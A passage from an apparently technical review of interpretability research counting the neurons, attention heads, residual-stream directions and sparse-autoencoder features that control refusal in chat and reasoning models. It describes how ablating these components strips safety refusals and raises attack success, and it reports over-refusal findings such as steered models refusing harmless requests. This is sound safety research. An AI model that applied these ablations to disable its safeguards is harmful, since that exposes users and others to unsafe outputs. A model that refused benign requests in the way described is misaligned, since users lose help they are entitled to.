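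That test replaced a neuron's activation with its average over harmless requests, as if the request had looked safe. Its effect was the drop in the probability that the response opens with a typical refusal word, averaged over 250 harmful requests. Almost any disturbance shifts this probability slightly, so Li and colleagues ran the same test on 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates. If $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average drop for neuron $n$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops for the controls, then

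$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the controls lower the refusal probability by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A neuron that lowers it by 0.009 is four standard deviations above that average, so its $Z$ is 4. Li and colleagues converted each $Z$ into a p-value, the probability that a neuron like the controls would have a $Z$ at least that large.

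With 500 tests, a plain 5% cutoff would let through about 25 neurons with no special role. Li and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the confirmed neurons to 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $k$ where the p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/500$, and confirms the first $k$ neurons. Confirming 50 neurons, for example, requires the fiftieth p-value to be at most 0.005. The p-values assume that the effects of control neurons follow a bell curve, so the true error rate could be higher if a few ordinary neurons have unusually large effects.

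After three rounds of this search, each model had 48 to 130 confirmed neurons, averaging 88, or less than 0.01% of the candidates. Replacing all of a model's confirmed neurons with their harmless averages lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests similar to those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset. In the seven models with complete results, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points.

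This average is more than 200 times smaller than 20,000, but the two experiments used different criteria for choosing neurons. Chen and colleagues added neurons until a model had acquired nearly all of the safety gain. Li and colleagues kept the neurons that individually mattered more than controls, which together do not account for all refusal. Ablating these neurons lowered refusal on a benchmark of direct harmful requests, with and without images, from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B. The two sets score 0.94 and 0.08 on the necessity formula given earlier. The count of 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-9B is therefore a poor estimate of how many neurons its refusals depend on.

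### Images mostly rely on the text neurons

Li and colleagues repeated the search with harmful images. They paired every image with the same neutral question, so that only the image was harmful. They also searched one more type of component than they had for text. They found between 0 and 9 neurons per model. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had none, but it refused only 6% of these images, so there was little refusal to explain. Gemma-4-31B also had none, even though it refused more than 90%.

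Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful images with the neutral question by 20 points on average, but ablating the image neurons changed refusal of direct harmful requests by only about one point on average. Ablating the image neurons lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on images like those in the search, but the effect on new images was small and inconsistent. This suggests that the image neurons respond to features of the original image set, more than four fifths of which came from one source.

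Refusals of images therefore rely partly on neurons that are also used for text. The search found no small, separate set of neurons behind the rest of the behavior, but there may be a large one. Testing neurons one at a time is better at finding behaviors that depend heavily on a few neurons, and it can miss a mechanism in which thousands each contribute a little.

### Refusal decisions and refusal phrases

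A model that no longer opens with "I'm sorry" may still decline to help. Li and colleagues measured this difference by counting refusals in two ways, once by keyword and once with another language model as the judge. On 472 harmful text requests, the drop in judged refusals for Qwen3.5-9B was only 9% as large as the drop in keyword refusals, so the ablation mostly removed the standard wording. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the judged drop was 1.9 times the keyword drop, so the ablation changed whether the model refused.

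Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, found a set of about 50 neurons that mostly controlled wording. They scored each neuron by multiplying how much its activation changed when they slightly altered a harmful request by how strongly its output favors words that open a refusal over words that open a compliant answer. Ablating the top-scoring neurons (0.014% of the total) changed the format of 80% of responses to 520 harmful requests, but only three responses complied, all with disclaimers. The set also depended on which opening word stood for refusal, since switching to an entirely different word left an overlap of only 30%. The same type of ablation reduced a Qwen model's preference for refusal words by 61% but had no effect in Gemma.

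Zeroing larger sets of neurons does change whether the model refuses. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons (about 460 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) whose average activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Zeroing them cut the refusal rate by more than half in six of eight models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The rate fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 90% to 58% in the 3-billion-weight model of the same family. In a related set of runs, average MMLU accuracy stayed within one point of the original.

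Herring and colleagues fixed the share at 0.1% in advance, so this figure too is an upper bound on the size of the smallest set. They also had a language model rate how far the answers complied with the harmful requests. These ratings rose by an average of 31% in the Qwen models but only 6% in the Llama models, even though the Llama models' refusal had fallen by 37 to 68 points. Evidently, the Llama models stopped refusing many requests without giving harmful answers to them.

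The same procedure found neurons that separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base versions of these models. Ablating them changed the content of the generated text but had no consistent effect on refusal. Most base models rarely refuse, so there was little refusal to remove. Still, the result fits the view that safety training gives a new function to distinctions the network has already learned.

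*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that controlling one neuron can suppress most refusals in the seven models tested. This result measures how strongly one neuron can affect refusal, not how many neurons normally produce it.

### Attention heads

As the previous section explained, more than half of the heads in Llama-2-7b-chat carry enough information to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. Far fewer affect refusal when ablated. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, measured each head $h$ with what they called the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships:

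$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta\setminus h)\big).$$

Here $p(q;\theta)$ is the probability distribution over the next token after a harmful request $q$, and $\theta\setminus h$ is the model without head $h$. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A head with a high score affects the response but does not necessarily promote refusal.

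Zhou and colleagues ablated each of the 1,024 heads in turn. Most ablations barely changed how often the model complied, but a few changed it greatly. Ablating the highest-scoring head raised average attack success on three sets of harmful requests from 0.04 to 0.64. They chose that head separately for each request, so this result alone does not identify one safety head. In a second experiment, they chose one head for a whole dataset, using a version of the score that compares internal representations. Ablating that head raised attack success by about 0.6.

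They reported that a single ablation changes 0.006% of the model's weights. A whole head contains about 0.03%, so the smaller figure seems to count only the weights they altered. When they searched for groups of heads, attack success peaked at about three heads. Larger groups made the model produce nonsense, which they counted as a failed attack. The peak therefore partly reflects when the model breaks down, and doesn't show that only three heads are involved.

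In one test, they replaced all the attention weights in the safety-trained model with those of its base model, and the hybrid stayed nearly as safe. The heads that refusal relies on could apparently support it before safety training. Ranking components by how much they changed during training, as Chen and colleagues did for neurons, could miss such components.

More recently, *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched heads and neurons together. It gave each component a mask that switches it on or off, and trained all the masks by gradient descent with a penalty that keeps the selected set small. The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B. The reported safety set contains 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons, where a neuron is any single output of a weight matrix. Removing it raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9% and preserved 92.1% of general capability. In a model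 with 1,024 heads, 3.03% is 31 heads, about ten times as many as the earlier group of three. Removing this larger set ends refusal almost completely, but it also reduces capability more than most of the neuron ablations above.

### Backup components

Searches that ablate one component at a time can undercount the components involved, because other components make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. Gong and colleagues developed conditional co-ablation to find these backups. They measure how much ablating a component changes the intact model's output, then repeat the measurement with a set of primary components already removed. The score is the second effect minus the first. A backup whose effect grows from 0 to 1 scores 1, while a component whose effect stays at 0.5 scores 0.

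They tested conditional co-ablation on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small described earlier. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head, from the eight already known, above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model and 50% for guessing. They also applied it to eight other models on induction, the continuation of repeated sequences, but not to refusal.

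The evidence that refusal has backup neurons comes from the repeated search rounds in the vision-language experiment. After each round, Li and colleagues fixed the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the whole search with a new probe and new controls. The first round found 38% to 78% of the final set, depending on the model. The three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the thinking version of Qwen3.5-9B they found 50, 55 and 25, so a single round would have missed most of that model's neurons.

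Some of the neurons found in later rounds may not be backups. Each round tested at most 500 of the roughly 2,000 neurons that passed the probe, so a neuron confirmed in the second round may have gone untested in the first. The search also stopped while it was still finding neurons, since the third round found 30 in Gemma-4-31B, one more than the second. For both reasons, 88 is better read as the average number that three rounds can confirm than as the total number that exist.

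### Zeroing and mean replacement

Zeroing and averaging can also give different counts, because they change a component by different amounts. Ahmad and colleagues measure that amount as a dose. Take two matched inputs on which a component has different activations. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ the second minus the first. Setting the activation to $v$ on the first input gives a dose of

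$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 swaps in the activation from the other input.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a harmful request and 1 on a matching harmless one. Replacing the 3 with the overall mean of 2 gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with the harmless value of 1, roughly what Li and colleagues did, gives −1. Zeroing it, as Herring and colleagues did, gives −2. If the activations were 11 and 9, the first two doses would not change, but zeroing would give −10. Zeroing can therefore disturb a neuron far more than any real input would.

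Ahmad and colleagues tested the scale on true-or-false judgments in four language models. They fitted a straight line to each downstream component's effects at doses of 1, 0 and −1. The line predicted the effects at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of the component's range. Below −1 the effects leveled off, so the line does not predict the effect of zeroing at a dose of −10. They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on name completion, but did not study refusal or longer answers.

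For refusal, the best evidence that the type of ablation matters comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ablated attention heads in two ways. One method shrank a head's output to almost nothing, which is close to zeroing. The other made the head attend equally to all the tokens it could see, so that it still produced an output, but an uninformative average. They used each method to search Llama-2-7b-chat for groups of one to five heads that refusal depends on. On one set of harmful requests, equal attention raised attack success by 0.68 on average, while shrinking the output raised it by 0.02. The ten highest-scoring heads under the two methods barely overlapped. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy may hide the importance of some heads when their output disappears. A misleading output may also disrupt refusal even when the model could refuse without the head, in which case the larger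 effect would overstate the head's importance.

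## How many directions in activation space control refusal?

We can also measure refusal by counting the directions that control it in the residual stream, which all layers share. In 2024, researchers found that removing one such direction stopped most refusals in the chat models of the time. Since then, others have found many directions that have the same effect, kinds of refusal that one direction does not control, and newer models in which removing one direction changes very little.

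### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

This vector, the difference in means, can be computed at any layer and at several token positions, which gives many candidates for each model. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing other behavior least.

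They tested each direction in two ways. Activation addition adds $r$ to the stream while the model reads a harmless request, to see whether the direction is sufficient for refusal. Directional ablation removes the stream's component along $r$ during a harmful request, to see whether refusal needs it. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, ablation replaces the stream $x$ with

$$x' = x - (\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

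For example, let $x = (5, 0)$ and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component of $x$ along $\hat r$ is 3, so ablation subtracts $(1.8, 2.4)$ and leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat r$. The two tests are not exact opposites, because Arditi and colleagues added $r$ at one depth but ablated it at every depth.

The experiment covered 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to answers that a separate classifier labeled unsafe. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. For instance, Gemma 7B refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

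Ablation had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of knowledge, science and math changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions about misinformation and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

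Ablating one direction throughout the stream is equivalent to removing one rank from every matrix that writes to the stream. The 32-layer textbook model described earlier has 65 such matrices, two per layer plus the one that turns tokens into vectors. Ablation therefore removes 65 ranks, compared with up to 1,344 in Wei and colleagues' six-rank removals.

Some refusal also survived ablation. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, attacks on three ablated Llama-2 models succeeded 61% to 80% of the time without a system prompt, but only 4% to 23% of the time with the default system prompt, which includes instructions to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the ablated models could still follow instructions, including those not to cause harm.

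"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes its finding as more of an "existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction. The finding shows that one direction can control refusal in the models tested, but leaves open whether other directions can too.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They adjusted a random vector so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. The resulting directions had fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, whereas ablating the optimized direction lowered it to 56.7.

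They then optimized several directions together to find a concept cone, a region in which every vector controls refusal. An $N$-dimensional cone contains all the vectors

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero, where the basis vectors $b_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. It excludes $b_1 - b_2$, because adding that vector would strengthen refusal along one basis vector and weaken it along the other.

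Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 vectors from each cone and measured attack success when ablating each vector alone. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest vectors became less effective. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

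Each direction in a five-dimensional cone has a substantial effect on refusal by itself, and researchers can choose any of them. The cone's five dimensions do not mean that researchers must remove five directions to stop refusal.

A network with only one refusal mechanism could have such a cone too. Suppose that later layers add two coordinates of the stream and refuse if the sum exceeds 1.5. A harmful request puts the stream at $(1, 1)$, where the sum is 2. Ablating either coordinate lowers the sum to 1, and ablating the diagonal between them lowers it to 0, so refusal stops in every case. A harmless request puts the stream at $(0, 0)$, and adding any vector of length 2 from the quarter-plane between the two axes raises the sum to at least 2, so the network refuses. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone therefore passes both tests, even though refusal depends only on the sum. With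 five coordinates, ablating one would remove only a fifth of the sum, which fits the finding that the weakest directions in larger cones have less effect.

### Why right angles do not guarantee independence

If two directions are at right angles, ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the network, but it can still change that component in later layers. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 1 along $v$ and 1 along $r$, and a later layer adds the component along $v$ to the component along $r$. The component along $r$ then rises to 2, but it stays at 1 if a researcher ablates $v$ first.

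Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means. They ablated each direction in turn and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $r$ and $v$ meet it if, at every layer $\ell$,

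$$\cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, r\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{v\ \text{ablated}},\, r\big),$$

and the same holds with $r$ and $v$ exchanged. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The equation thus requires that ablating $v$ leave the stream's alignment with $r$ unchanged everywhere in the network.

Penalizing violations of this rule during the search produced several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each suppressed refusal more than a random direction did, though the directions found later were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, attack success rose as more of these directions were ablated together, and ablating four raised it more than ablating the difference in means did. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such gain.

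The independent directions are better evidence for several mechanisms than the cone is, because each contributed something the others did not. However, Wollschläger and colleagues enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt and optimized every direction toward the same target responses. The count also depends on the kind of direction, since in Gemma 2 2B one direction found by averaging controlled refusal about as well as three or four independent ones.

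### Steering dimensionality

In October 2026, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, proposed a definition of how many directions a behavior needs. They take a subspace spanned by $k$ directions and measure two scores. $S_{\text{add}}(k)$ is the share of responses that show the behavior and remain coherent when the directions are added, and $S_{\text{abl}}(k)$ is the share that no longer show it and remain coherent when the whole subspace is ablated. A behavior has steering dimensionality $t$ if both scores satisfy

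$$S(k+1) \ge S(k)\ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t)\ \text{ for } k \ge t.$$

Control must therefore improve, or at least not worsen, up to $t$ dimensions and then level off. If one, two, three and five directions gave scores of 40%, 70%, 90% and 91%, the dimensionality would be 3. If they gave 90%, 91%, 90% and 91%, it would be 1. Without a further requirement, constant scores of 10% would also give a dimensionality of 1, so Wang and colleagues require control to be reliable as well. They do not set a numerical threshold for reliability or for how close the later scores must be to each other.

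They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For refusals triggered by safety training, they used three statistical methods to extract directions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests, and adding more brought little improvement. All three methods found an effective direction in the Qwen model and two did in the Llama model, so different directions again gave similar control.

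Wang and colleagues also tested refusal on instruction, in which the model is told to refuse every request, including harmless ones. They extracted directions by contrasting refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless questions, but even five dimensions did not give reliable control. Ablation was still ineffective in the Llama model, and in the Qwen model it reduced refusals but also made responses incoherent. Ablating the directions found for safety refusal had little effect on refusal on instruction in either model.

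This partly agrees with the Llama-2 results, in which the model still refused after ablation when it had instructions to avoid harm. Wang and colleagues' newer models, though, still refused after ablation only when instructed to refuse every request, not just harmful ones.

Each test set contained 50 requests, with three sampled answers to each. If each request counts as one observation, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points, so a small gain from a second direction could go unnoticed. Both models are also small.

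The comparison between the two kinds of refusal is also weakened by where the directions come from. The safety directions come from the end of the request, before the model has answered, while the instruction directions come from the end of a finished response and may describe the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. The failure of five dimensions could therefore mean that refusal on instruction needs more directions, that the method found the wrong ones, or that no fixed set of directions controls it.

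### Newer reasoning models

In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, a single direction often has much less effect on refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) studied four Qwen3 models and, for comparison, the non-reasoning Qwen2.5 7B. Winninger trained a nonlinear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests and extracted the directions along which the classifier's output changed fastest. The table gives attack success, which required that the model not refuse and that its answer be harmful.

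| Model | Intact | Difference in means | One classifier direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Ablating one direction in Qwen3 8B removed little refusal, while ablating five removed most of it. In Qwen3 14B, ablating five had little effect. One direction may have been less effective because the contrast pairs covered four languages, although the same data gave an effective single direction in Qwen2.5 7B. Ablating up to ten random directions left refusal unchanged in Qwen3 8B and 14B. In Qwen3 1.7B, ablating random directions raised attack success from 0.22 to 0.45, so some of the effect of ablating refusal directions in that model may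 come from general disruption.

Adding the main direction made Qwen3 8B refuse harmless requests. Adding the second induced some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth had no clear effect. Qwen3 8B has no obvious steering dimensionality under Wang and colleagues' definition, because ablation keeps improving through five directions while addition gains almost nothing after the first.

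How the directions are found also matters. Five directions gave an attack success of 0.73 in Qwen3 8B, but Winninger's version of the cone search reached only 0.34 with five, and a method based on topics reached 0.37. Winninger considers the measurement of refusal the study's main problem. The two language models that judged the answers agreed 84% of the time.

Single directions are even less effective at reversing refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the best direction that kept the output coherent reversed only 4% of refusals on a varied set of new requests. Another direction removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the model incoherent. Without a coherence check, that result would have looked like strong evidence that a single direction controls refusal.

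The chain of thought may explain part of the difference. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) steers a reasoning model under two conditions, one with its written reasoning held fixed and one in which the model can rewrite it. The fixed text partly counteracted the steering. A chain of thought produced under steering also affected refusal after the steering stopped. Refusal therefore depends partly on text the model has already written, which a count of directions in the residual stream can miss.

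### Can experiments identify "the" refusal direction?

Different directions can have the same effect because later layers don't respond equally to every change in the stream. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, formalized this. For a small change, adding $\alpha v$ to the stream changes the model's output scores by approximately $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each score responds to each coordinate of the stream. If $v_0$ is a vector that $J$ maps to zero, then

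$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv.$$

Adding $v + v_0$ therefore has the same effect as adding $v$. The vectors that $J$ maps to zero form its null space. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent, and adding vectors and observing the output cannot alone identify which one the model uses.

If the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, adding $(1, 0)$ has the same effect as adding $(1, 5)$, although the angle between the two vectors is 79 degrees.

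The theorem has limits when applied to real models because it relies on the linear approximation and $J$ changes from prompt to prompt. To be undetectable on every prompt, $v_0$ would have to lie in every prompt's null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how little the activations vary in most directions, but they acknowledge that they did not verify that those directions lie in it.

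The study tested five traits, including formality and politeness but not refusal, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random vector at right angles to a steering vector barely changed how strongly a classifier detected the trait. The average difference was about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the study's 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. The random vector still shifted the scores for the next token by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. Most of these vectors were therefore not in the null space, since they changed the output in ways that the trait classifier did not measure.

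Ablation can distinguish some vectors that addition cannot. In the two-coordinate example, let the stream be $(3, 2)$. Ablating $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 2)$, which removes everything the output depends on. Ablating $(1, 5)$ leaves $(2.5, -0.5)$, so the output hardly changes. Arditi and colleagues' requirement that a direction pass both tests therefore rules out some directions that addition alone would accept. It still does not single out one direction, as the cones and the different extraction methods show. The evidence supports the claim that a model has at least one direction that controls refusal, and often many. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limit "representational, not functional", since a steering vector can work reliably without being the one the model uses.

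### Control and representation

The dimension of control is the number of directions that researchers must add or remove to change a behavior reliably. It can differ greatly from the dimension of representation, which is the number of directions needed to describe how activations vary when the behavior occurs. For example, if activations vary along ten directions across refused requests, but only one of those directions affects whether later layers produce a refusal, the dimension of representation is 10 and the dimension of control is 1.

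Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, in which a model refuses a benign request, such as one to translate a sentence with alarming wording. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they counted how many principal components (the directions of greatest variation) covered 80% of the variance in the activations. The count was substantially higher for over-refusals. This count measures representation rather than control, and it includes variation in task and topic that may have nothing to do with refusing.

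They also computed a separate refusal direction for each task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and measured how much of each set a single direction could capture. In the Llama model, the best single direction captured 79.7% of the set for harmful requests and 46.9% of the set for over-refusal. The gap was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B (78.9% and 74.6%) and Gemma-3-4B (73.5% and 67.3%). The claim that over-refusal has a higher dimension is therefore well supported only for Llama.

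To test whether one direction controls refusal, Maskey and colleagues ablated the Llama model's direction for harmful requests. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%, and over-refusal fell from 55% to 25%. Task-dependent steering eliminated over-refusal and lowered refusal of harmful requests less than ablation did, to 30%. One shared direction thus affects over-refusal but cannot correct it without weakening refusals that the model should make.

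An average direction works poorly when the activation differences being averaged point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds, for steering in general, that it works better when individual differences align more closely with their average. If 100 differences of equal length were all at right angles to one another, each would have a cosine of only 0.1 with their average. A difference in means can always be computed, so finding one is not evidence that a single direction controls the behavior.

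### The angle between two kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for different reasons. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions that separated each kind of request from ordinary questions had a cosine similarity of 0.252, or an angle of about 75 degrees.

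The squared cosine shows how much ablating one direction removes from the other. If $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, ablating $u$ from $v$ leaves $v - (u\cdot v)u$, whose squared length is

$$1 - (u\cdot v)^2 = 1 - \cos^2\theta.$$

The measured cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75 degrees, has a square of 0.064, so ablation removes 6.4% of the vector's squared length and makes the vector only about 3% shorter. In Maskey and colleagues' larger dataset, the directions for over-refusal and for refusal of harmful requests were much closer. The cosines between them were 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma-3-4B, so ablation would remove 45% and 81% of the squared length.

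Two directions 75 degrees apart still overlap more than they would by chance. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional stream would share about 0.03% of their squared length on average. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because both directions use the same ordinary questions for comparison. Khindkar and Povarova fitted each direction to only ten prompts per category, too few to estimate the angle precisely, although they found a similar cosine of 0.28 in the 2B model.

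They also tested what the directions do, since later layers can connect even directions at right angles. Ablating features aligned with one direction mostly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal. Adding a harmful-request direction to questions about the model left at least 80% of the refusals in place but changed their wording. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions.

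*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals due to ignorance also have their own direction. Adding either this direction or the safety direction generally made models refuse more, but the reasons they gave depended on which direction was added. The effect was largest in Llama and smallest in Gemma. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal and reports that their directions differ geometrically, but adding any of them has nearly the same effect on refusal and over-refusal.

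## How many sparse dictionary features make up refusal?

A refusal direction found by averaging blends everything that differs between refused and answered requests. Researchers can also count a finer unit, the features in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). By intervening on these features, they have found sets involved in refusal that range in size from one feature to 2,702. The sizes vary partly because researchers train the dictionaries separately from the language model and can make them as large as they like.

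### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. Given an activation $x$, the encoder computes a list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength $z_i$ by that feature's own direction $d_i$ and adds up the results:

$$z = f(Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

The function $f$ sets weak features to zero, and training determines $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions. Researchers run a lot of text through the language model, collect its activations at one layer, and adjust the SAE to make the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ small while using few features. Some SAEs have a penalty for using more features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) instead uses a TopK SAE, which keeps the 50 strongest of its 32,768 features for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

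The residual stream in Kazei's main model has 2,048 dimensions, so the dictionary has 16 features for every dimension. The extra features let an SAE separate concepts that share dimensions in superposition. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. After training, they or another language model label each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

The reconstruction $\hat x$ is never exact. Explained variance measures its quality as 1 minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total variance of the activations. An SAE whose total squared error is half the total variance has an explained variance of 0.5.

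### Ablating and amplifying features

Researchers test a feature's role in refusal by ablating or amplifying it. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, ablate a set of features $S$ by setting their strengths to zero, decoding the rest, and adding back the SAE's original error. This amounts to subtracting what the chosen features contributed:

$$\tilde x = x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i d_i.$$

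Suppose $x = (3, 4)$ and the SAE reconstructs it as $(2, 4)$, using one feature of strength 2 along the first axis and one of strength 4 along the second. Ablating the first feature leaves $(1, 4)$, so a third of the activation along that axis remains as error. Some researchers discard the error, which would leave $(0, 4)$. But discarding it changes the activation from $(3, 4)$ to $(2, 4)$ even when no feature is ablated, and that change alone may affect the model's behavior.

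Researchers amplify a feature by adding its direction to the stream or by clamping it, which means holding its strength at a fixed high value on every token. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped one of 24,576 features in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Refusal of unsafe prompts on one benchmark rose from 58% to 96%, but refusal of safe prompts also rose, from 6% to 68%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.8% to 36.0%, although the model refused none of the questions.

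Clamping one feature therefore raised refusal, but not selectively. The loss of accuracy may have little to do with refusal, because clamping a feature for Western philosophy lowered accuracy even more on some benchmarks. Holding any feature far above its usual strength may disrupt later layers.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions and SAE features across eleven categories of requests. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that need an ability the model lacks and questions that treat it as a person. Two more cover requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer, and the last covers benign requests that models tend to refuse. The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat, all released in 2023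 or 2024.

For each category, they computed a direction as the difference in means between 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. In Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and over-refusal, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime. Repeated samples from a single category gave directions with average similarities of 0.97 or more, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

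The researchers then added each direction while Gemma responded to 200 test prompts. Half were requests it should refuse and half were benign, and the unsteered model refused 50% of each group by design. At the strengths used for the main comparison, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. That alone would be weak evidence of a common trade-off, because almost any strong push toward refusal could produce similar rates.

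Results at lower strengths are more informative. At one intermediate strength, the direction for questions that treat Gemma as a person gave 95% refusal and 38% over-refusal, while the direction for crime gave 98% and 66%. Doubling the strength of the first direction raised its rates to 100% and 66%. The two directions therefore reach nearly the same trade-off, but at different strengths. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen, where it left both rates near 50%.

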